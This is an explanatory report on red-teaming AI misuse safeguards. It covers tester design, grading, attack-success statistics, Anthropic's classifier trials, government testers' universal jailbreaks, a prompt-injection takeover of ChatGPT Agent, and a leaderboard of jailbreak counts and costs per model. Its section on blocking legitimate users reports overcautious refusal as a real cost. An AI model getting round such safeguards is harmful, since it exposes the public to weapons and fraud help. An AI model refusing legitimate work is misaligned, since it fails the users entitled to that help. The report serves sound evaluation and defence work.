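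They also want the testers to be more capable, on average, than the novices they stand in for. The developer hires contractors with a record of getting round safeguards, and gives them at least the resources a novice would have: money, the internet, other AI models and access to black markets. For an inexperienced actor, the institute's *Early lessons* instead recommends imitating the actor's limited experience, perhaps by taking prompts from recorded conversations with such users. That makes sense for finding out how much a novice would learn from a model, but it would be risky in a test of safeguards, because a novice can copy a jailbreak that somebody much more skilled has posted online.

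Testers' pay matters because a tester who stops trying produces the same result as a strong safeguard. Clymer and colleagues' contractors get a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. Participants in a parallel public bounty earn money only for requests they get the system to answer. Sharma and colleagues ran a similar programme, which paid a participant up to $15,000 depending on how many of ten questions the system answered.

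Nobody on the red team should own shares in the developer, because a shareholder gains if the model goes on sale. Employees have a milder conflict of interest, and they may share blind spots with the people who built the safeguards. Using outside contractors reduces both problems but doesn't remove them. The developer still pays the contractors, and they may hope to be hired again. A bonus for defeating the safeguards helps counter the incentive to go easy on the developer, though having an outside body choose the testers would probably be more convincing.

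### Grading an answer

A grader scores each answer a tester submits from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the pre-mitigation model's. In this design, the pre-mitigation model is a version that the developer has trained to answer everything.

This comparison is necessary because jailbreaks can make a model's answers less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 while it answered a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. Someone using the second jailbreak might bypass the safeguards and still get an answer that is probably wrong.

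Many automated graders couldn't record the difference. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six and lists four that return only a yes or a no. A finer score needs a rubric, a list of the details a useful answer would contain. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write a rubric for each question, then used a model to check answers against it.

The test's designers then have to choose how detailed an answer must be to count as a failure of the safeguards. Sharma and colleagues reported that no participant got all ten answers at half the detail of an unguarded model, and that nobody got more than six at about the same detail as an unguarded model. The first standard is easier for participants to meet, so it gives a more cautious picture of the safeguards, but half the detail is an arbitrary threshold. The missing half might be common knowledge, or it might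 include the one step at which amateurs always fail.

Outside testers may also lack an unguarded version of the model they are testing. Timm and colleagues built their rubrics from the answers of another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, after bypassing its refusals. Their scores therefore depend partly on the knowledge DeepSeek's model contains. A model with more knowledge could give harmful details that the rubrics don't list, and one with less could score low even if its safeguards did nothing.

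The automated graders also make mistakes. Timm and colleagues had their own red-teamers label 600 jailbreak attempts and compared the labels with the graders' verdicts. The graders marked 2.3% of the failed attempts as successful but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, including 33% of those in biology. Missing successful attempts makes safeguards look stronger than they are. The labellers were not specialists in weapons or biology, so they could judge whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for an expert to check, but not whether it was correct.

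### Hours per answer

Each tester's results form an evasion cost curve, which relates the number of requests answered to the time spent trying to get past the safeguards. If the system really banned testers' accounts, they would waste much of the test opening new ones, and the results would be more erratic. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* notes that testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, which is a more general reason to test them separately.

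Clymer and colleagues keep testers' accounts open in the main test. Whenever the system would have banned a tester, the organisers tell her and add time to her total, so she still has a reason to be careful. A second red team estimates how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust its results for methods the team can't legally use. The developer needs to do this only once for a given set of checks, and may be able to use existing studies instead.

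Suppose the second team needs six hours, on average, to replace a banned account. In the main test, a tester works through 20 requests about CEO fraud. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Requests answered | Hours spent on jailbreaks | Bans so far | Total hours, with six per ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 14 |
| 3 | 15 | 2 | 27 |
| 5 | 30 | 4 | 54 |
| 10 | 33 | 4 | 57 |
| 15 | 36 | 5 | 66 |

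The first five answers took her 54 hours, or almost 11 hours each. The next ten took 12 hours in total, because after about 30 hours she found a jailbreak that works on most of the set. Reporting only the average of 4.4 hours per answer would hide this difference. A fraudster who needs only three answers faces a little over a day of effort, while one who needs five could get fifteen with little extra work.

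Converting bans into hours is a simplification. A ban that comes with a report to the police could end an amateur's project, while someone who already has several accounts would hardly notice it.

The patching schedule also needs adjusting, because a tester can work faster than a real novice. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the safeguards are updated daily and a novice with a universal jailbreak is limited to three usable answers a day, so he would get about three before the next update. A tester could run through the whole set in an afternoon. To make the test comparable to real use, the developer patches the test system every 24 hours or after every three answers, whichever comes first. The tester in the table would then have had to find a way past the patched safeguards at least three times during her fast stretch, and her last ten answers might have taken days.

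If testers seldom find jailbreaks, the developer will have few chances to see whether patching works. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of each jailbreak they do find and giving them to different testers, to see what might have followed from the same discovery.

The developer then combines the testers' curves into a single distribution and extends it past the end of the test. The extension is a guess about what attackers will find later, and Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous testing partly because this guess is so difficult. The developer enters the extended distribution into an "uplift model" to estimate the risk.

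### Time, information and training

The tester in the table would have looked unsuccessful if the organisers had stopped her after 20 hours, with fewer than five answers and no sign of the jailbreak that produced the next ten. Cunningham and colleagues' results suggest that this could happen in practice. Testers found four jailbreaks, in an average of 27 hours each, that got answers to all eight target questions past an older set of Anthropic's classifiers. They found only one for a newer design, and it took 100 hours, so a test with a limit of 40 hours per person would have missed it.

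These hours are also rough, because the testers reported their own time. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort in their programme from usage logs, calibrated against participants' reports, at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Cunningham and colleagues instead mostly compare systems by the number of serious jailbreaks per query. Queries are easier to count than hours, but this measure treats a thoughtful query and a careless one as equal effort.

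The choice of testers can matter more than the total hours of testing. In Cunningham and colleagues' bounty for a third design, participants sent 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that got full answers to all eight questions. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty later found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

What the organisers tell the testers also affects the result. Clymer and colleagues describe three ways of handling the answers to the target questions:

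- The testers don't know the right answers and pay a heavy penalty for each wrong submission. This comes closest to real life, where acting on bad information sets a criminal back.
- The testers don't know the answers but can submit as often as they like, perhaps once every five minutes, and see their score each time. Clymer and colleagues use this version in their example.
- The testers know the answers from the start, so they can see at once where the model has gone wrong and steer it back. This gives them an advantage no novice has, and the organisers have to stop them from simply feeding the answer to the model and asking for it back.

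The first two versions become less reliable in a long-running programme, because testers start to get questions whose answers they have already seen. The third avoids this but makes the safeguards look weaker.

Testers may also need to know how the safeguards work. If the developer plans to publish a description of them at launch, attackers will read it, so the testers should have it too. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, including higher usage limits and sometimes the model's weights. Security companies do something similar when they let a tester start from inside a client's network. Extra access gives outside testers a more dangerous version of the system, so the developer may have to vet them more carefully and restrict what they can do.

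Training on testers' attempts can undermine even a well-run test. If a developer retrains its classifiers on everything the testers tried, and the same testers then fail in the next round, the safeguards may have improved in general, or the classifiers may only have learned those testers' habits. In Clymer and colleagues' design, the developer doesn't train on the testers' attempts except through the ordinary patching that users' jailbreaks would also trigger. The developer therefore gives up some useful training data. If it wants to use that data, it could bring in new testers for the next round.

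### Blocking the wrong people

A system that refused every request would pass all of these tests, so a test of robustness also has to measure how often the same safeguards block legitimate users.

In Sharma and colleagues' bounty, an early version of their classifiers withstood more than 3,000 hours of attack by human testers, but it refused far more often than later versions did. A later version increased refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but they tested it with automated attacks. The bounty therefore doesn't show that a system with so few extra refusals would have withstood the same human testers.

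Cunningham and colleagues handled this better. When they compared the older classifiers with the newer design, they set both to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, so neither could gain an advantage by blocking more. They also ran their final system on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so the share of exchanges flagged wrongly should be lower.

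But an average over all traffic can hide a heavy burden on a few people. If one conversation in a thousand concerned dangerous pathogens, and every flag was on one of those, a rate of 0.05% would mean the system flagged half of them. Most users would notice nothing, but a vaccine researcher might find the assistant useless. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* asks developers to publish false-positive rates on harmless prompts and to break down safeguard performance by category of biological risk. It also recommends extra oversight wherever a developer relaxes restrictions for vetted researchers.

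## What can red-team results prove?

Most tests of safeguards produce an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, under stated rules, that obtain the harmful help sought. The rate depends on the safeguards, but also on which requests the testers chose, how many tries they had at each one, what counted as success, who or what graded the answers, and how good the attackers were. If a developer reports that the rate fell from 5% to 2% after an update, the system may have become safer, but a change in any of these conditions could also have lowered the rate.

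### One try or a hundred

The term "attack success rate" is slightly misleading, because researchers usually report the share of requests that attackers got answered, not the share of attempts that succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone can therefore raise the rate by allowing more tries per request.

Suppose two assistants face the same 100 requests for help with fraud. Assistant A never answers 50 of them, answers another 40 on 1% of tries, and answers the last ten on half of all tries. Assistant B answers every request on 2% of tries. If each try is independent, the expected results are:

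| System | One try per request | Best of 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| Assistant B | 2.0% | 86.7% |

With one try per request, A looks more than twice as bad as B. With 100 tries per request, B looks far worse. An attacker's chance of success on any B request rises to 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, while half of A's requests stay blocked however long he persists. Both rates are correct, but the single-try rate suits a fraudster who loses his account after one attempt, and the 100-try rate suits one who can leave a program running overnight.

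Published studies have compared success rates from a single try with success rates from many. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests to one of Meta's Llama 2 models, against 31% for an earlier method. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the earlier method had received one answer per request, while the new one had chosen the best of 392. Even if each try has a 1% chance, 392 tries give a 98% chance of at least one success. When Chouldechova's team ran a similar experiment, the one-try rate stayed at about 20% under most settings, so the repeated tries seem to explain much of the apparent gain. In another test, they sent a Llama 2 model undisguised requests 50 times each, and it answered 83% of the requests at least once. The most successful of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, though with a different grader.

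Rankings can also reverse on real systems, as they do in the table. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that did worse on a single try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. They explain this by the way the chance of success varies between requests, which they describe with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. From n tries at each request, a tester can then estimate the rate for a larger number N:

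rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)^α

The exponent α comes from fitting the curve to the results, and it is small when many requests almost never succeed. If attackers had succeeded on 60% of requests after 100 tries and α were 0.4, the formula would predict about 84% after 1,000. Predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract (1.25 according to the introduction), compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Without much extra testing, evaluators can therefore avoid reporting only the one-try rate, which makes safeguards look stronger. The fitted curve applies only to the same requests, attack and grader, and it assumes that the attacker learns nothing between tries.

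### What the requests and the success rule measure

Some of the requests in published tests are barely harmful, so a system that answers them may just be working properly. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, and the models they tested answered between 31% and 52% of them without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests in the political category, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

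The rule for what counts as a successful attack matters as much. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, discussed below, human labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model at least partly complied with the request, even if its instructions would fail in practice. A stricter rule, requiring help as good as an unguarded model's, would give a lower success rate for the same answers. Both rules are useful, but subtracting a rate measured under one from a rate measured under the other would be meaningless.

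Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft conclude that two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately. They found that published definitions of the rate are often ambiguous and that the code released with a paper often leaves out how the rate was calculated. A developer comparing its own system before and after an update can keep the requests, the number of tries and the rule for counting a success the same, but someone comparing two companies' published rates usually can't.

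### Graders that make mistakes

Holding everything constant still isn't enough if the grader makes different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the rate that an imperfect grader will report, on average, when each request gets one try:

reported rate = (share of successes it catches × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Suppose attackers succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader judges 80% of the answers from each correctly. On the first system, it catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures, so it reports a 60% success rate. On the second, it catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures, so it reports 46%. The second system appears much safer, although the two are equally vulnerable. Which system looks safer can even depend on the grader. In one study that Chouldechova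 and colleagues cite, a rule-based grader rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet as easier to attack than Claude Haiku, while a ChatGPT grader ranked them in the opposite order.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared a classifier built for grading with three general chat models instructed to do the same job. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, but 16.5% of those it flagged were harmless. The chat models caught between 6% and 65%, so the choice of grader alone could make a serious weakness look minor. Gao also altered harmful responses so that graders changed their verdicts. Two human annotators checked a sample of 80 successful alterations and found that the harmful content remained in all of them.

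*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four widely used graders did little better than chance at judging the output of attacks, when compared with more than 6,000 human labels. The result is narrower than the title makes it sound, because people labelled only answers that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful. This excluded the plain refusals that graders presumably get right. But doubtful cases like these largely determine an attack success rate, because testers usually count an attack as successful as soon as the grader flags one answer.

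False alarms also accumulate over repeated tries. Timm and colleagues' graders, described in the previous section, wrongly marked only 2.3% of failed attempts as successful. If these errors were independent, a system that never gave harmful help would still appear to fail on 90% of requests after 100 tries at each (1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰). In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied on many tries had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

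Using several graders is of limited help. The same researchers found requests on which their graders agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong. A better remedy is to have people check a sample of answers from each system and each attack, then correct the rate for the errors they find. Testers can also require several flagged answers to a request before counting it as a success.

### No successes in 300 tries

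Now suppose the grading is perfect and the testers fail in all 300 tries. If the tries are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The testers can therefore give about 1% as a 95% upper bound on p, because if p were any higher, they would have had less than a 5% chance of failing every time. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this bound at roughly 3/n after n failures and no successes.

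If the true success rate were at the 1% bound, an attacker who also has 300 tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The clean test can't rule this out, though the true chance could be zero. To hold an attacker with 300 tries to a 5% chance of success, the developer would have to get the bound down to about 0.017% per try. That would take roughly 17,500 clean tries, almost 60 times as many as the attacker has.

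Real tries are also not independent, because testers often write many requests from the same few templates, and a system that refuses one version will probably refuse the next. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the usual correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of tries by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With 25 requests per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 300 tries provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 3%.

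Learning is a bigger problem for the calculation, because no single value of p describes an attacker who improves. His chance of success rises as he learns from refusals, and a universal jailbreak pushes it towards 100% on nearly every later request, for him and for anyone he shares it with. Three hundred failures before he finds the jailbreak are therefore very little evidence of how the next three hundred attempts will go.

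Kaur counts campaigns rather than prompts, so an expert who sends 100 prompts, each shaped by earlier replies, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different person to start again with nothing carried over. Counted this way, clean results look like much weaker evidence. After one failed campaign, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a similar campaign would succeed is 95%. After ten failed campaigns it is about 26%, and it takes 59 to bring it below 5%. Few developers could pay for 59 independent expert teams, so most can't establish a bound that low by counting campaigns alone.

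### How much should a clean result change anyone's mind?

Most of Kaur's paper deals with what red-team results can prove. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, takes the sizes of eight public test sets, assumes various rates of harmful answers, and calculates how much evidence a clean result on each set would provide. The paper contains no new attacks.

The calculation compares two possibilities, that a system gives harmful answers at some rate p or at half that rate. A clean result is more likely from the safer system, and the ratio of the two likelihoods measures the strength of the evidence:

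((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

Suppose a system gets a clean result on 520 requests, the size of the popular AdvBench set. If the failure rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07. The clean result is then nearly 14 times as likely from the safer system, which is strong evidence. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so the same result is only weak evidence.

Kaur derives two theorems from this. A standard of evidence and a maximum test size together set a boundary rate of harmful answers. A clean result from a test within that size can meet the standard above the boundary but not below it. If the largest test is 100,000 independent tries and the standard only requires halving the odds that the system is the riskier one, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that the rate of help with weapons of mass destruction falls below the boundary, because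 nobody has reliably measured such rates. If it does, developers would need another kind of evidence, since more of the same tests would not be enough.

The standard should depend on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with no view either way, Kaur calculates that it should ask for 915 tries without a failure where the suspected failure rate is 1%, and 9,204 where it is 0.1%. Seven of the eight test sets have at least 299 requests, enough that a system that fails 1% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of getting through without a failure. None is large enough to do the same for a system that fails 0.1% of the time. These comparisons concern only the number of requests. Two of the eight sets don't measure resistance to attack, as one tests for excessive refusals and the other consists of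 multiple-choice questions.

Kaur claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. At a rate of 1%, finding no harmful answers in 520 requests provides 1.4 times as much evidence as finding one. This is true but less surprising than it sounds, because both results favour a safer system. A system with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers in 520, and one with half that rate would give two or three, so finding one favours the lower rate and finding none favours it more strongly. A single harmful answer still proves that the system can produce one. Kaur treats whether it can as a separate question, which no clean result can settle.

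The paper's more useful point is that a skilled red team's high success rate elsewhere doesn't by itself make its failure informative. A failed campaign is good evidence that a system is strong if the same campaign would probably have broken a weak system and failed against a strong one. For example, if a campaign would break 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, one failure multiplies the odds that the system is strong by nine. If it would break 85% of strong systems instead, even five failures together would multiply those odds by less than nine.

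To estimate the first rate, testers need to run the red team on a positive control, a system with a known weakness, and check whether the team finds that weakness. Kaur notes that laboratories often build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. The second rate is harder to estimate, because someone has to decide in advance which systems are acceptably safe. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful answers and tries. Without those counts, outsiders can't even calculate the simple bound.

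### Fixed tests against attackers who adapt

The calculations so far take the attacks as given. The jailbreaks in a fixed set worked on some earlier model, and the developer has had time to train against them, so a good score may mean only that the developer has blocked those particular attacks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested how much difference it makes when attacks adapt to the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They chose an attack suited to each defence and adjusted it according to how the defence responded. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two that a fixed test had broken in as little as 1% of cases failed in over 95%. The team also ran a competition with more than 500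 participants, who succeeded in every scenario they attempted, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. The researchers checked the successes by hand, so grader error doesn't explain the gap.

This is strong evidence that fixed tests overstate robustness, but it doesn't show that misuse safeguards are useless. Several of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads for an innocent user. The team also tested each defence alone, whereas a company would normally combine several and ban accounts. They gave the attacker a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much it would cost to break. A defence that falls to a well-equipped laboratory might still stop an amateur with a few hundred pounds.

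No one kind of attacker always finds the most weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues consider skilled people more effective than existing automated methods. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite for one open-weight model. With the same number of queries, an adaptive program found 47 weaknesses, fixed templates found 18 and human experts found 12. The categories tested included data theft and deceptive behaviour by the model, so the result may not carry over to misuse. It also comes from the program's own developers, and a limit on queries suits a program better than a person who thinks for an hour between attempts. Still, a model developer that had hired only the experts would have missed most of what the program found.

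### Refuting robustness and supporting it

One verified success is enough to refute the claim that nobody can get a certain kind of help from a system, but no number of failed attempts can prove it, because the next attacker may try something new. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that this is true of computer security in general, where observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. He adds that he used a six-letter password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident. That didn't make the password secure, though it would be hard to prove that he had needed a better one.

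Some breakable systems are better than others. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor objects to dividing systems into secure and insecure ones, since every large system has some vulnerability and would count as insecure. A safeguard that takes a fraudster two months to break is better than one that takes him an afternoon.

Herley's argument still allows narrower claims that tests can support. "This system is safe" has no time limit and covers every possible attacker, whereas "An amateur with 40 hours and $1,000 has less than a 5% chance of getting this help" specifies a goal and assumes limits on the attacker. If those limits are wrong, a successful attack can show it.

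Measuring effort lets evaluators quantify such a claim. Suppose testers spend 3,000 hours on a system without finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries come at a constant rate per hour, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one per 1,000 hours, so an attacker with 40 hours has at most about a 4% chance of finding one. The combined risk from many attackers may still be alarming, because 500 of them would have 20,000 hours between them, and the same bound allows up to 20 discoveries on average in that time.

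Assuming a constant rate is weak for the same reason as assuming independent tries. If the 3,000 hours came from 300 people who spent ten hours each, they would probably miss a jailbreak like the one that took 100 hours to find in Cunningham and colleagues' tests. The testers' campaigns should therefore last at least as long as a real attacker's.

Conservative assumptions can compensate for some of what testers don't know. If testers as skilled and well rewarded as those in Clymer and colleagues' design fail, a novice with the same time and tools would probably fail too. But testers can be more skilled than real attackers and still be less patient, fewer in number or equipped with worse software, and an advantage in one respect doesn't necessarily make up for a shortfall in another. The developer can defend a bound for people who are no better equipped than its testers in any respect that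 matters and who use the system as it was when tested.

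## How have the safeguards of real AI systems fared?

Anthropic has published tests of several generations of its Constitutional Classifiers. These tests show how one safeguard fared as people kept attacking it. Government testers and independent researchers have examined more companies' systems and found weaknesses that the developers had missed.

### Anthropic's classifiers

The first trial, which Sharma and colleagues reported in January 2025, is now mainly of historical interest. It was the ten-question bounty programme, in which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack prototype classifiers that screened for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, though participants extracted some harmful information.

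Sharma and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks because they were worried about non-experts. Someone without training needs detailed help with nearly every step, and he needs reliable answers because he can't check them. A jailbreak that works on four questions in ten would leave him stuck. The same jailbreak might be enough for a trained chemist with one or two gaps in her knowledge, so the trial is much weaker evidence about skilled attackers.

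Sharma and colleagues tested their later, more permissive classifiers, which screened for help with chemical weapons, on automated attacks kept out of the training data. The model refused over 95% of these attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Anthropic then continued to test its own design. In tests that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026, red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about the same kinds of weapons. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

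| Design | Queries sent | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (the older design) | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads each reply together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| A two-stage version of that classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the older design worked on all eight questions. Nobody in the 2025 trial had found a jailbreak that worked on every question, but the prototype in that trial blocked far more traffic. This suggests that much of the prototype's strength may have come from how often it refused requests.

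The newer designs had less than half the older one's rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are small. If the first two designs in the table were equally vulnerable, and red-teamers found jailbreaks at a constant rate per query, a split of 13 to 2 or better for the newer one would still happen about a quarter of the time. The designs also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, though Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection. They also changed the questions and the bounty for the two-stage version.

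The evidence for lower cost is stronger. The single classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair. That cost fell by a factor of 5.4 when a small classifier screened all traffic and sent only about a tenth of it to a larger one, along with other engineering changes. A final design, which also uses probes on the model's internal activations, cut the cost by a factor of more than 40. Lower cost matters for safety because a company is more likely to leave an inexpensive safeguard running on all its traffic.

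Red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours on the final design. Cunningham and colleagues report that it had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities of all the systems they tested, and that no jailbreak got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. They counted the four universal jailbreaks against the older design by an easier standard, which required only half that detail, so the results don't show a fall from four to zero. No one in the two-stage version's bounty met the harder standard either, but experts working outside the bounty later broke it.

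All of these figures come from Anthropic, which built the classifiers, chose the questions and ran the grading. It also published several results that reflect badly on its earlier work, which is some reason to trust the rest.

### What government testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested systems from several companies and looks for universal jailbreaks directly. By December 2025, when its *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out, it had found one in every system whose safeguards it had tested. With these jailbreaks, its testers reliably got forbidden information about as accurate as a similarly capable model would give without safeguards. Defenders therefore can't count on a jailbreak making a model's answers much less accurate, although the two that Cunningham and colleagues measured did.

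AISI compared the safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests concerning biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

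This comparison shows how much the best safeguards improved, but it is a poor guide to the industry as a whole. AISI picked two systems, did not name them, and reported one time for each. Part of the difference arose because one developer had left open a known weakness, which a competent company can fix with existing methods. Seven hours, about one working day, would be a serious obstacle for a novice who had to discover the jailbreak himself, but not for one who found it posted online.

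AISI also reports that progress has been uneven. Some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. For the same model, its testers needed much more time to find a jailbreak for biological misuse than for other kinds of harmful request. AISI suggests two reasons: developers build some classifiers for only one category of harm, and categories with fewer legitimate uses are easier to block without disrupting legitimate users. By that reasoning, defences against fraud are probably weaker than defences against biological misuse. Coverage could be patchy even within a category, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

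AISI found little sign that more capable models are harder to fool when it compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public red-teaming competition. Capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes a slight upward trend, but one that is small next to the 40-fold difference, which it attributes to targeted investment by companies. That explanation is plausible, though nobody has tested it by giving the same model a larger or smaller safeguards budget.

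In February 2026, AISI reported an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Testing with the companies' help

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), get much of their access through voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described what the two bodies had found.

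*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found weaknesses before and after release, including universal jailbreaks. One of these led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the fault. The institutes also built a program that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic gives no hours or counts, so its account shows that government experts could break the classifiers but not how much effort it took.

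According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began testing OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and GPT-5. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. Some required changes to the product, and others required changes to how OpenAI enforced bans or trained classifiers. Testing the complete product was especially useful because AISI found configuration faults that let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation.

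Both companies gave the testers far more access than an ordinary criminal would have. Anthropic provided unprotected versions of its models, documents about the design of the safeguards, and the classifiers' scores as the testers worked. OpenAI let AISI read its monitoring models' reasoning and switched off account bans. This access makes testers more likely to find a weakness in the time they have, but it also makes the number of weaknesses they find a poor guide to how many a criminal would find from outside.

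OpenAI reports AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger over the collaboration. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. An attacker whose account was monitored would therefore probably have been banned before he finished. If that is right, the system could be broken in testing but was better protected in use, provided that someone acted on the flags and the attacker couldn't spread his attempts over many accounts.

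OpenAI made that assessment public. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration and the unusual access, but does not repeat the judgement or add any figures. NIST, the US standards agency, confirms that CAISI's work led to security improvements and refers readers to the companies' posts. OpenAI also mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, in three campaigns. Like the rest of the post, this figure is OpenAI's own, and without results it shows only that the company made an effort.

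CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent dealt with a different danger, in which the user is the victim. Its experts found an attack that let an outsider take control of the computers the agent could reach and impersonate the user on websites, and that worked about 50% of the time. OpenAI fixed the fault within one business day. CAISI at first thought the software flaws it had found were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. It discovered the danger only when it combined the flaws with an attack on the model, so testing the software and the model separately would probably have missed it.

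### The AI Security Leaderboard

AISI's trends report does not name the systems it compares, so customers and regulators can't use it to find out which ones have strong safeguards. FAR.AI's leaderboard names the systems it compares. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested seven models from four companies through the interfaces that outside programmers use, with both their 1,000 random combinations of jailbreak techniques and their expert's 500.

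The 67 techniques fall into four broad groups: ways of framing the request, additions that reinforce the framing, changes to the form of the text, and scripted follow-up messages. Most came from public sources. Every attack was static, meaning it did not change in response to the model's answers.

The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert search found 385 for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither search found any for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 or for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

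Timm and colleagues also estimated how much a thrifty attacker with their tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the remaining candidates on about a hundred. They counted near-identical jailbreaks as less than one each, because ten versions of one idea expose a system less than ten separate ideas would.

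| System | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

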